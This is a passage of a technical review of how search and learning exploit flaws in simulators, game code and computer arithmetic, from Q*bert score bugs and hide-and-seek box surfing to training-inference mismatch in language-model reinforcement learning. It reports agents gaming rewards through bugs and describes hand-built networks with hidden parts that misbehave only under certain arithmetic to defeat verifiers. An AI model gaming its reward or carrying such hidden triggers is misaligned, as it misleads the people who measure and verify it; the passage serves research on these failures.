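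Lehman and colleagues classify this story as a case of a misspecified fitness function, but the error was in the model of carbon. The physicists did want low energy, and a perfect model would have given the piled-up atoms a terrible score. Sims's toppling creatures, by contrast, would have kept their scores in a perfect simulator.

### Unwritten rules in games and rule engines

A game program is also a simulator, but its specification is less clear because the program itself may be the only full statement of the rules.

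In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train neural networks to play Atari games. In each round, the program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, played one game with each, and averaged the best 50 to get the next network, giving the better ones more weight. In *Q\*bert*, the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. One trained network finished the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the network gained close to a million points before time ran out.

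According to Lehman and colleagues, the best previous score was around 24,000, and the game's score counter, which only goes up to 99,999, rolled over many times. They add that the original developers of *Q\*bert*, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

The trick was unreliable. The same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in their starting conditions, which included up to 30 idle moves. Its average over the 30 games was 263,242, roughly what eight scores of a million and 22 low scores would give. Two other training runs with the same settings averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Chrabaszcz and colleagues noticed the bug by watching recordings of the games. They could not explain it and do not report a fix.

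*Back to Basics* also describes a second trick, in which the player jumps off the platform when an enemy is close behind, so that the enemy follows and dies. The player loses a life each time but earns enough points for the enemy to gain the life back. According to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz, the game instead fails to count the jump as a lost life because of a known bug. The network is exploiting an error only if this second account is correct. Under the first account, the trick follows the game's rules and the score rewards dull play.

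Babak Hodjat was testing EC-Star, a system that evolves sets of logical rules on many computers at once, when it produced a solution to a multiplexer problem that seemed to have too few rules to work. A multiplexer uses some of its inputs as an address to select which of the other inputs to pass on. The experimenters expected to find a bug in the scoring, so they tested the solution on every possible input, and every answer was right. When they read the rules, they saw that the solution relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated them.

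The smallest multiplexer shows how order can replace rules. It has an address a and two data inputs, d₀ and d₁. If each rule must be true on its own, the full description needs four:

- if a = 0 and d₀ = 1, output 1
- if a = 0 and d₀ = 0, output 0
- if a = 1 and d₁ = 1, output 1
- if a = 1 and d₁ = 0, output 0

If the engine stops at the first rule that applies, three are enough, namely the two that output 1, followed by "otherwise output 0". The last rule is false by itself and works only because the engine reaches it last. (Hodjat's evolved rules were for a larger problem and were presumably less tidy.)

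The solution was correct, so nothing needed repair. It still depended on the engine it ran on, because an engine that evaluated the rules in a different order could give wrong answers. It is unclear whether selection favoured this dependence. Lehman and colleagues don't say that the score rewarded short solutions, and a short solution may simply have been easier to find.

### Agents that learn by reinforcement

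Evolution has no special talent for finding such errors. Reinforcement learning also strengthens actions that pay only because of a bug.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes how OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes, walls and ramps. The hiders had time to prepare while the seekers could not move, and agents could grab objects or lock them in place. Agents earned no reward for handling objects except through the game itself. The simulation used MuJoCo, a physics engine common in this kind of research.

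*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection of anecdotes, describes the errors that OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents found. The first playground had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it for ever. The researchers added a boundary and a penalty of 10 points for any agent that went too far outside a square 18 metres wide. Later the hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the boundary and the seekers could not use it. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter.

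The program moved OpenAI's agents by applying a force directly to their bodies, whether or not they were on the ground, instead of having them push against the floor. When an agent on top of a box held on to it, the force moved both. A real person can't drag a box they are standing on, because pulling on the box produces an equal and opposite push on the person. The designers had chosen the applied force as a convenient substitute for walking and hadn't considered this situation, in which it broke Newton's third law.

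Running away is different because an endless flat floor is consistent with the laws of mechanics, so even a perfect simulator would have allowed this behavior. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that they could have listed the case under faulty rewards instead.

In a test that researchers built on the strategy game *StarCraft II*, where each learning agent controlled one unit of an army, the agents learned to leave the battle. Rewards rose during training, and the problem went unnoticed until somebody looked at the agents' behaviour. They were running out of the zone in which the test software controlled them. Outside it, the game's built-in player took over, and it was good at winning. The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer intervene. The fault lay in the software that connected the game to the learning algorithm, not in the game's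 physics or rules.

Strange behaviour alone does not show that a simulator is wrong. When researchers removed the rule that ended a trial once a simulated humanoid fell over, a training method that rewards variety produced a humanoid that slid along on its hips with its feet in the air. Dharna and colleagues describe this as exploiting bugs in the physics engine, but they do not identify one. A real body can also push itself along on its hips. Establishing exploitation would require evidence that the humanoid's speed came from an error in the simulator, such as a flaw in its friction model.

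### Simulators learned from data

A simulator's rules can also be learned from data. Engineers record what happens in an environment, train a neural network called a world model to predict what comes next, and let an agent practise against the predictions. Running a world model can take much less computation than running the original environment, but its rules are whatever the network predicts, including in situations that never occurred in its training data.

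In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one network to compress the frames of a game based on *Doom*, in which the player must avoid fireballs, and a second to predict the next compressed frame. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small controller entirely inside the game predicted by the second network. In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from ever firing in some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller's movements could make it disappear.

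The controller could do this because it received the internal state of the prediction network as well as the picture. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The network also used the controller's actions to make its next prediction, so the search could find sequences of actions that put the network in states where it predicted no fireball. Such states are usually far from the training data, and the network's predictions there have little to do with the real game.

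One remedy is to make the model's predictions random, with a "temperature" setting that controls how random they are. A trick that depends on one exact sequence of predictions then often fails. But if the temperature is too high, the game becomes so random that it is hard to learn.

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, reports that when the model's predictions had too little randomness, policies usually got the perfect score of 2,100 in the generated game but did worse than random play in the actual one. Exploitation may explain only part of this large reality gap. If almost any policy scores 2,100, the scores don't distinguish good policies from bad ones, and the selected policy fails in the real game because it has learned very little. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation, because the controller's own movements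 caused the error that helped it.

*AgentGarten* (2026) returns to hide-and-seek, with one hider and one seeker, in a world that is partly coded and partly learned. A conventional physics environment tracks the objects, and a neural network draws what each agent sees. The agents are pretrained systems that can reason about a game afterwards and revise how they play. They reproduced the main tool-using strategies of the 2019 study, in which agents had needed about 25 million games to start building shelters and another 75 million to start using ramps against those shelters.

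This result is about how quickly agents find strategies and is not evidence that they exploit the learned part. What they could exploit is probably limited because the learned part draws the picture while the environment determines who wins. A badly drawn picture can mislead an agent, but it can't make a box disappear from the environment. In Ha and Schmidhuber's work, the same network drew the fireballs and determined whether they existed, so the controller didn't face this limit.

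### Can a world model be safe to search?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a world model can contain errors without offering anything to exploit. Let J(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns in the real environment, and let Ĵ(π) be what it earns in the model. The paper calls the pair exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

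The model ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order. A model can get every score wrong and still be safe if it ranks the policies correctly.

The main result is that when policies can vary continuously, almost every model allows some change of policy that raises predicted reward but lowers real reward. At any policy, the gradient of J points in the direction in which real reward rises fastest, and the gradient of Ĵ does the same for predicted reward. Suppose that at some policy both gradients are nonzero and the angle θ between them is not zero, and let g and ĝ be the two gradients scaled to length 1. A small step along ĝ − g then changes predicted reward in proportion to 1 − cos θ, which is positive, and real reward in proportion to cos θ − 1, which is negative. Such steps are ruled out only if the two gradients point the same way wherever neither is zero, and the paper proves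 that the model then ranks all policies correctly (leaving aside the trivial case in which one of the two environments gives every policy the same reward).

Restricting the search to a short list of policies does not guarantee safety either. An earlier theorem about reward functions shows that, apart from some degenerate cases, any finite list of policies allows an imperfect but harmless substitute for the true reward. The 2026 paper gives a counterexample to the corresponding claim for world models.

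The theorem is strong, but exploitability is a weak property, because a single wrongly ranked pair of policies makes a model exploitable, even if the two are almost equally good and no search would ever compare them. In practice, the angle matters a great deal. Below 90 degrees the model is still a useful guide, as in physics-aware training. A search goes wrong when it reaches policies for which the model's errors are large enough to reverse the direction, as happened with the fireball controller.

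The paper therefore also defines a relaxed version that tolerates small errors, and derives a "safe horizon", a length of time within which the model cannot mislead a search by more than the tolerance. The horizon is limited because prediction errors accumulate with each step, much as energy does in the Euler spring.

### Making a simulator unreliable on purpose

Roboticists met the reality gap early because testing thousands of controllers on a real robot takes so long that they turned to simulators. One way to close the gap is to model everything accurately, but this is slow and never fully succeeds. Nick Jakobi of the University of Sussex proposed an alternative in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (1997). He argued that a simulation needs to be accurate only about the things a controller uses, provided that the experimenter can prevent controllers from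 using anything else.

He divides a simulation into two parts. The "base set" consists of the interactions between robot and world that the experimenter has modelled and that controllers may rely on, such as the way a sensor responds to a nearby wall. Everything else is an "implementation aspect", something the program needs in order to run but that has no counterpart in reality. The method treats them differently:

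1. Vary each implementation aspect so much from trial to trial that a controller can do well consistently only by ignoring it.
2. Vary the base set slightly from trial to trial, so that controllers tolerate the difference between the model and the real robot.
3. Score each controller on its average over several trials, which favours controllers that succeed in all of them.

The variation has to happen between trials, because evolution can exploit constant noise like any other constant feature of the simulator. In an earlier experiment, Jakobi and his colleagues added extra noise to the sensors and motors of a simulated robot, at the same level in every trial. Some controllers evolved to use the noise, and they did very well in simulation but failed miserably on the real robot.

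Jakobi tested the method with a Khepera, a round robot less than 6 centimetres wide. It had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on one side, and turn towards the same side at a T-junction. His simulation contained no T-junction. The simulated robot drove down one corridor, and then the program turned it 90 degrees and put it in the middle of a second corridor. This looked just like a junction from the front of the robot, but the wall behind the robot was continuous where a real maze has an opening. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that part of the wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest.

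He also varied the corridors' length and width (from 13 to 23 centimetres), the starting angle and the size of the lit area. To account for errors in the base set, he gave the wheels a random bias in each trial and changed the sensors' response. The program took about 300 lines of code.

A typical evolved network made the correct turn in all 60 trials on the real robot. Twenty of those trials were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation. Evolution took about four hours on a workstation, whereas the same number of tests on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months.

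Sixty out of 60 is an excellent result for one network on one task. It doesn't show how much of the success came from the variation, because Jakobi did not run a comparison with the false wall kept the same in every trial. The earlier failure with constant noise supports his explanation, but it involved different tasks.

In Jakobi's second task, a robot on an overhead frame had to use a camera to drive towards a white triangle and avoid a white square. An earlier group had evolved controllers for this on the real machine in about 36 hours. Those controllers were about 80 per cent reliable in suitable lighting but failed completely under flashing lamps. Jakobi's simulation assumed very little about vision. On a scale from 0 to 15, a point on a white shape had a brightness of 14 or 15, a point on the black wall could have any value from 0 to 13, and a point on the floor or ceiling could have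 any value. He reports that controllers evolved in this simulation were extremely robust in the real arena, even in very noisy conditions.

Jakobi acknowledges several difficulties with the method. The experimenter has to find the implementation aspects before varying them, and some are "quite subtle and hard to spot". If the base set leaves out something the task needs, no controller can succeed. If the variation is too great, evolution produces nothing reliable. The method therefore replaces controllers that fail on the robot with runs that may fail in the simulator, where failure uses fewer resources.

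### Predicting transfer and randomising the domain

In 2013, Koos and colleagues proposed the transferability approach, which keeps an ordinary simulator and tries to learn where it can be trusted. The experimenters run a few controllers on the real robot and compare each one's behaviour with the simulator's prediction. From these comparisons, a program learns to estimate how well an untested controller would transfer to the robot, given a description of its simulated behaviour. Evolution then selects for both a high simulated score and a high transferability estimate. If this method were applied to Sims's swimmers, it would lower the estimate for the twitching ones once a similar swimmer had failed in real water.

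The main advantage of this method over Jakobi's is that nobody has to know what is wrong with the simulator. However, it needs a robot during the search, and it avoids behaviours that the simulator gets wrong even if they would work well in reality. Because the estimate comes from a learned model, the search can also find controllers that score too highly, and only further tests on the robot will reveal them.

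Domain randomisation applies Jakobi's idea to larger simulators and to reinforcement learning. At the start of each trial, the program draws a set of physical properties ξ at random, such as masses, friction, motor delays or lighting. The policy is trained to maximise the average J(π, ξ) over these draws. If the real robot resembles some of the simulated ones, a policy that works on nearly all of them should work on it too. Jakobi's random corridors and wheel biases were a small version of this method, and his 60 trials are an early measurement of how well its results can transfer to a real robot.

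Training maximises a policy's average result across the simulated robots, whereas Thompson and Layzell used the worst result across their four chips. A policy can therefore still fail badly on a few kinds of robot, possibly including the real one. Wider ranges of simulated properties are more likely to include those of the real robot, but they also make the task harder and favour cautious policies that suit no robot particularly well.

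Experimenters still choose the ranges by judgement. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, write that evolved controllers need varied conditions to cross the reality gap, but that the field lacks methods for analysing the effect of those conditions and therefore for choosing suitable ranges. They are referring in particular to variation in a robot's starting state and sensor noise. Jakobi described the same difficulty 25 years earlier, when he advised experimenters to base the variation on their own idea of how inaccurate their simulator was.

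Randomisation also protects only against errors that vary with the randomised settings. If a simulator uses Euler's method, a twitching limb gains energy whatever the friction, mass or lighting, so a policy trained on a million random combinations of these settings can still depend on that energy. To prevent this, the experimenter would also have to vary the time step or the integration method.

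## Rounding, overflow and other effects of computer arithmetic

A simulator with correct equations of motion can still produce wrong results, because a computer approximates real numbers with a fixed number of bits. It rounds off whatever doesn't fit, and there is a largest and a smallest number it can hold. These effects are usually negligible, and people who design simulators and neural networks treat them that way when they write their specifications in ordinary mathematics. But a search that scores candidates on a real computer can find cases where the effects matter.

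### Floating-point numbers

Most numerical software uses floating-point arithmetic, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, a fraction and an exponent, and its size is the fraction multiplied by two raised to the exponent. The common 32-bit format has 23 bits for the fraction and 8 for the exponent. More fraction bits put neighbouring numbers closer together, and more exponent bits allow larger and smaller numbers.

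BF16, a 16-bit format widely used to train language models, has only 7 fraction bits. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078, and between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. If a program adds 1 to 256, the result rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 has no effect either. If it adds the two ones first, it gets 256 + 2 = 258. A sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions.

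In the 32-bit format, the smallest positive number with full precision is m = 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. The next number up is larger by only an eight-millionth of m, but the gap between m and zero is much wider. "Denormal" numbers, which have reduced precision, can fill this gap. Some software turns them off and sets any result smaller than m to zero, an effect known as underflow.

Underflow can be modelled as an operation F that returns any input of size m or more unchanged and returns 0 for anything smaller. A linear operation must satisfy F(x + y) = F(x) + F(y), but F(0.6m) + F(0.6m) = 0 while F(1.2m) = 1.2m, so F is not linear. F can also turn a weighted sum into an AND gate: if a and b are signals that are each 0 or 1, F(0.6m·a + 0.6m·b) is nonzero only when both are 1.

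### Feldt's aircraft brake

A number can also become too large to store. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for a simulated system that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. A cable catches the aircraft's hook, and the controller varies the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt wanted a quick but smooth stop and expected the search to take many generations.

Lehman and colleagues report that nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The controllers were creating forces so large that the stored number overflowed, and the program sometimes recorded a force of zero. Since the score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot, a force of zero received a perfect score.

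Rolling over to zero is typical of integers, whereas standard floating-point numbers become infinite when they overflow, so the program may have converted the force to an integer at some point. Since a force of zero would not stop an aircraft, the simulator presumably calculated the stress separately from the aircraft's deceleration.

The case still meets all three conditions for exploitation. The score depended on the overflow, the overflow is not part of the mechanics of braking, and selection favoured controllers that caused it. With correct arithmetic, such enormous forces would have scored terribly, so the fitness function was not at fault. Feldt later proposed using evolution to find software bugs, and Lehman and colleagues count his papers among the important early work in what became search-based software engineering.

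### A linear network that computes nonlinear functions

Jakob Foerster set out to use underflow, whereas Feldt had come across overflow by accident. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes Foerster's experiment. A neural network normally applies a nonlinear function after each layer of weighted sums. Without that function, extra layers add nothing in exact arithmetic, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

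Foerster left the nonlinear functions out. His network took the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, passed them through two layers of 512 values each, and produced ten outputs, one per digit. The program divided the first layer's values by 2¹²⁵ and multiplied the final outputs by 2¹²⁵. In exact arithmetic these two steps cancel. On the computer, any value smaller than one half before the division was smaller than m afterwards, and the software, TensorFlow, set it to zero. (TensorFlow's matrix multiplications kept denormal numbers, but its other operations did not.)

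He trained the network with evolution strategies, the family of methods that also produced the *Q\*bert* player. His version used the scores to estimate a slope. If θ stands for the parameters, σεᵢ for the random change to copy i, and S for the score, the program moves the parameters in the direction

(1/nσ) · Σ S(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

This is an average of the random changes, in which changes that led to higher scores have more weight.

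The evolved network correctly classified more than 99 per cent of its training images and 96.7 per cent of the test images, compared with 94 and 92 per cent for a deep linear network trained by backpropagation. OpenAI mentions the tiny values only for the evolved network, so the two runs may have differed in both scale and training method. It also reports no transplant test, such as running the evolved network with denormal numbers turned on. But underflow is the likely explanation, because a better training method could hardly raise a truly linear classifier from 94 to 99 per cent on the same images.

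Foerster chose underflow in advance and scaled the network's values down to where it occurs, so the experiment demonstrates deliberate use. It doesn't show that ordinary training uses underflow, because values in ordinary networks are rarely near 10⁻³⁸.

### What a training method can register

Foerster used evolution strategies because the software that calculates slopes for backpropagation is, in OpenAI's words, "blind to these nonlinearities". The program defines F's output as equal to its input, so backpropagation treats the slope as 1 everywhere. The real slope is 0 below m and 1 above it, and the output jumps at m. Evolution strategies try changes of finite size, so if a change moves a value across m, the jump affects the score.

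Calling backpropagation blind to rounding is slightly too strong, because it can adjust the parameters to compensate for rounding. As in physics-aware training, the loss comes from a real run and includes every error. But backpropagation cannot calculate how changing the parameters would change the rounding, so the gradient does not guide training towards making more use of it.

Reinforcement learning of language models combines the two approaches. A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, by calculating a probability for every possible next token and drawing one at random. In training, it writes several answers to each question, and a program gives each answer y a reward R(y), such as 1 if the answer is correct. If π(y) is the probability that the training program calculates for the answer, the basic update follows the average of

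R(y) ∇log π(y)

over the sampled answers. The rewards come from real outputs, as in evolution strategies, but the slopes come from backpropagation.

Let μ(y) be the probability with which the computer actually produces the answer, and write log μ(y) = log π(y) + e(y), where e is the effect of the arithmetic. The true slope of the average reward is then the average of

R(y) (∇log π(y) + ∇e(y))

The training program has no formula for e, so it omits the second term. The arithmetic still influences training through the answers that are sampled and rewarded, but the program doesn't account for how changing the parameters could change the arithmetic's effect.

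Reinforcement learning falls between the other two methods. Suppose rounding leads a model to write a correct answer that it would otherwise almost never write. The answer is rewarded, and the update raises its probability under the ordinary formula. After enough updates, the model writes the answer whether or not the rounding helps. Evolution strategies don't tend to remove the dependence on rounding in this way, since they can improve the score just as well by strengthening it.

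### Two programs for one model

The term e is often large enough to cause problems because most reinforcement learning systems for language models use two programs. A fast inference engine writes the answers, and a separate training engine recalculates their probabilities and computes the gradients. Both load the same parameters and would calculate the same probabilities in exact arithmetic.

Training and inference engines produce different results because they do the arithmetic differently. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) points out that they can add the same numbers in different orders, and that inference engines often store some intermediate results in only 8 bits. The engines also divide the work differently among kernels (small programs that each perform a numerical operation on a graphics processor), so they round at different points.

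*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from a model with 8 billion parameters. The inference engine began an answer with "The problem states that there exist real numbers". After "states", the training engine gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break instead of "that". The two engines gave nearly the same probability to most of the other tokens in the sentence.

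A few tokens whose probabilities differ greatly between the inference and training engines may cause most of the harm to training. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes runs in which the inference engine could give a token a probability above 0.4 when the training engine gave it only 0.01. The two engines' probabilities for the other tokens in the same answer differed by about 0.001. One or a few tokens with the large mismatch often caused training to collapse.

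*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two consequences of the mismatch. First, the updates are biased, because the answers are sampled from the inference engine's policy, μ, but the gradients are computed for the training engine's policy, π. Second, the parameters are tuned for the training engine's arithmetic, but users get a model that runs on the inference engine's. This second consequence is a small reality gap, with the training engine as the simulator.

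Training runs can also collapse for other reasons, such as a bad reward or badly chosen settings. To isolate the effect of arithmetic, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces VeXact, an inference engine that uses the training engine's model code and always adds numbers in the same order. The two engines then produce identical results, down to the last bit.

The cleanest comparison used a simple learning rule that makes one update from each batch of answers. With an ordinary inference engine, a model with 30 billion parameters improved until about step 280 and then got worse. Its reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 in training and from 0.293 to 0.067 on separate competition problems. With VeXact, the same model reached 0.753 in training and 0.534 on the competition problems.

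Smaller models gave similar results when trained with GRPO, a more common method that makes several updates from each batch. GRPO compares each token's new probability with its old one, which can come from either the training engine or the inference engine. Reward eventually fell almost to zero when the old probability came from the training engine, and to about 0.4 when it came from the inference engine. With VeXact, reward stayed at about 0.93. Runs with other random seeds and another family of models supported the result.

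This is strong evidence that differences in arithmetic can ruin a training run by themselves, but they are not the only cause of instability. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) reports that a method for reducing random variation in the updates also prolonged stable training and kept the two engines closer together. The two findings are compatible if the mismatch does more harm when updates are noisy. *Router Drift Control* (2026) notes that matching the arithmetic does not reduce staleness, the gap that arises when the training engine learns from answers written with older parameters.

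### Correcting the mismatch

Some remedies leave the arithmetic unchanged and reweight the data. They multiply each token's contribution to the update by k = π/μ, where π is the token's probability under the training engine and μ is its probability under the inference engine. A token that is twice as likely under the inference engine therefore gets half the weight. This removes the bias in principle, but a few tokens or answers with very large ratios can dominate the update, so practical versions cap the ratio or discard tokens or answers whose ratio exceeds a limit.

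Qi and colleagues tested such corrections on 1,460 mathematics problems. The starting model solved each problem between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, so a sound method should bring its accuracy close to 100 per cent. In BF16, training without a correction collapsed after accuracy peaked at 73 per cent in one software framework and 84 per cent in another. Capping the ratio for each token raised the peaks to 82 and 88 per cent but did not prevent the collapse. Discarding whole answers with large ratios kept training stable, but the model learned slowly and reached only 95 per cent.

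Their own remedy was to switch both engines to FP16, an older 16-bit format. Its 10 fraction bits make it eight times as precise as BF16, but it has only 5 exponent bits, so it cannot hold numbers above about 65,000 and loses precision below about 0.00006. To stop small slopes from underflowing, the program multiplies the loss by a large factor before calculating the slopes, then divides them by the same factor. With FP16, the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller, and accuracy reached 99 per cent.

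Qi and colleagues conclude that low precision is the root cause of the mismatch. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, offer evidence that agreement matters more. They looked at compilation, which rearranges a program to run faster and often merges several kernels into one. If operation f comes before operation g, separate kernels round the result of f to BF16 before passing it on. A merged kernel keeps it in 32 bits. With R for rounding to BF16, the two results are

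R(g(R(f(x)))) and R(g(f(x)))

Training was stable when both engines used compilation or neither did, but collapsed when only one did. Turning compilation off in the inference engine made its arithmetic coarser, yet stabilized runs in which the training engine was also uncompiled.

Ke and colleagues then left the inference engine as it was and changed where the training engine rounded. Keeping 32-bit intermediate results in the part of the network that encodes each token's position was enough to keep all four models they tried stable, and the training engine's calculations took at most about 2 per cent longer. In the three models where they measured the effect with parameters held fixed, the change reduced the average mismatch by only 3 to 22 per cent. The average mismatch is therefore a poor guide to the risk of collapse, which fits the finding that a few tokens can trigger one. The experiments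 covered two sets of mathematics problems and one family of models, so other models may be sensitive to rounding in other parts of the network.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to rounding differences, because they send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny difference can make the training and inference engines select different experts and so perform quite different calculations. One remedy from 2025 records which experts the inference engine selects and makes the training engine use the same ones.

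Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that such disagreements greatly increase the number of extreme ratios. They also show why a fixed cap treats tokens unevenly. If p is the training engine's probability for a token and ε is the difference between the two engines' log-odds, then

k = p + (1 − p)e^ε

A discrepancy of e^ε = 1.5 gives a ratio k of 1.45 when the token's probability p is 0.1, but only 1.005 when p is 0.99. A fixed cap on k therefore mainly affects tokens the model is unsure about. Yu and colleagues cap ε instead, which tightens the cap on k for confident tokens. Their method had the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models they trained.

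Some engineers run inference in 8 bits or fewer because it is faster, although this widens the mismatch with the training engine. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a system that accepts the extra mismatch and reweights the tokens to correct for it. *QaRL* (2026) describes one in which the training engine simulates the inference engine's low-precision arithmetic and reweighting corrects for the remaining mismatch.

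### Sensitivity or exploitation

The results above show that training is sensitive to arithmetic. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* makes the stronger claim that the optimiser "exploits numerical artifacts" in the training engine's calculations.

A formula from *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) makes the claim more precise. Let J(π) and J(μ) be the average reward of the model as each engine runs it, and let a prime mark the values after an update. Then

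J(μ′) − J(μ) = [J(μ′) − J(π′)] + [J(π′) − J(π)] + [J(π) − J(μ)]

The middle bracket is the improvement under the training engine's arithmetic. If the optimiser exploited that arithmetic, the middle bracket would grow, but the first bracket would fall and cancel the gain.

The main evidence comes from a small test in which the experimenters recalculated the probabilities of earlier answers after an update. Over the first ten steps, 17.3 per cent of the tokens became less likely when the update should have made them more likely, or the reverse. With VeXact, no tokens moved in the wrong direction. Updates clearly failed to carry over from one engine to the other, but random rounding could also reverse the sign of many small changes, so the test doesn't show that training favoured updates because they exploited rounding.

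The method also has no obvious way to find such updates, because backpropagation does not account for how parameters affect rounding in the training engine, just as it would not have accounted for the underflow in Foerster's network. The best reason to keep the question open is that the mismatch often grows before a collapse. Qi and colleagues saw cases in which one engine gave a token a probability near 1 and the other near 0, and they suspect a bias in the optimisation. But part of the growth may have a simpler explanation. Under the formula from Yu and colleagues, the same numerical discrepancy produces larger ratios if a failing model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens it generates.

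A fairer test would compare real updates with random parameter changes of the same size. If the real updates improved performance much more under the training engine's arithmetic than under the inference engine's, and the random changes did not, selection would be the better explanation. Until someone reports such a result, Feldt's brake remains a much clearer case of exploitation than anything in the training of language models.

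### Proofs about ideal arithmetic

Differences in arithmetic also matter after training. They shift benchmark scores slightly, and they can also affect proofs about a network's behavior. Some engineers use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change to an image below a set size will alter a network's answer. Many of these proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its calculations, so the proofs may not hold for it.

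*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows that rounding error can invalidate a verifier's proof that a network's answer is robust, meaning that no permitted change to the image will alter it. The network's output varies continuously with the image, so if it gives a robust answer for one image and a different answer for another, some image between them has an answer that is only just robust. The safety margin for that image can be smaller than the rounding error. The paper reports images that a verifier had proved safe, but for which a permitted change altered the network's answer on a real computer.

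These images lie at the edge of what the verifier can prove, so it could exclude them by requiring a margin larger than the possible rounding error. That error is usually small in an ordinary network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks built to defeat this kind of safeguard, with hidden parts that change the network's answers depending on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of the additions.

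The precision-sensitive networks worked as designed, with one misbehaving in 32-bit arithmetic and another in 64-bit arithmetic. When the hidden part was active, a network correctly classified only some of the images that the original network had got wrong. The order-sensitive networks also switched behaviour between computing environments, except for one that very few orders of operations could trigger. The paper still counts that network as unsafe, because a sound verifier should detect the danger in any environment where the network might run.

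People built these networks by hand, and neither paper shows ordinary training producing one. They matter mainly when a network comes from someone the user doesn't trust. The order of additions can depend on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs processed at once, so a network could pass every test on one server and misbehave on another. A verifier can guard against this by covering every kind of arithmetic the network might run on, but this makes the proof harder. Engineers can instead fix the precision and the order of operations, as VeXact does, and prove the guarantee for that arithmetic alone. The network then runs more slowly, because it can't always use the fastest order for the processor.

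## Searching for fast programs on real processors

Engineers who want a program to run fast usually design it around the processor's physical details. They can automate this by running many candidate programs on the real chip and keeping the fastest ones that give correct answers. This is intrinsic evaluation, as in Thompson's experiments, so any property of the chip that affects speed can influence the search. But the score also depends on a timer and a correctness check, and a program can raise its score by exploiting those instead of the chip.

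### What makes a program fast

A graphics processor (GPU) can often calculate faster than its main memory can supply numbers. For example, neural networks use a function called ReLU to replace negative numbers with zero. To apply it to a matrix of 4,096 by 393,216 32-bit numbers, the GPU must read 6.4 gigabytes and write another 6.4 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 moves at most 4.8 terabytes a second to and from memory, so this takes at least 2.7 milliseconds, no matter how fast the GPU does the arithmetic.

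Small, fast memories also sit close to the arithmetic units. A program that applies several functions in a row saves time if it keeps the intermediate results there instead of sending them to main memory and back. Programmers call this fusing the operations. Fusing helps much less when arithmetic is the bottleneck, as in large matrix multiplications.

The units work in parallel, and on Nvidia's chips, threads normally execute the same instruction in groups of 32. If a condition sends threads in the same group down different branches, the whole group has to go through both. Recent chips also have Tensor Cores, units that multiply small blocks of matrices very quickly, but only in certain number formats. One of these formats, TF32, keeps the range of 32-bit numbers but shortens the fraction. The H200's Tensor Cores are twice as fast in another format, BF16, as in TF32.

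### Matrix multiplication as a game

The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of single numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that searches for algorithms that need fewer multiplications. It represents matrix multiplication as a three-dimensional array of numbers and treats the search as a game. Each move subtracts a pattern that stands for one multiplication, and the system loses one point per move. When only zeros remain, the moves make up an algorithm that is correct for all matrices of that size.

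AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49 in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76.

An algorithm with fewer multiplications can still be slower, because it may need more additions and move more data. Fawzi and colleagues therefore also rewarded short run times on real devices, tuning some algorithms for a GPU and others for a TPU, Google's processor for neural networks. They report that the tuned algorithms multiply large matrices faster than human-designed ones on the same hardware. These algorithms give correct answers on any chip, but their speed advantage is specific to the device they were tuned for, because the run-time reward depended only on how quickly that device adds, multiplies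 and moves blocks of numbers.

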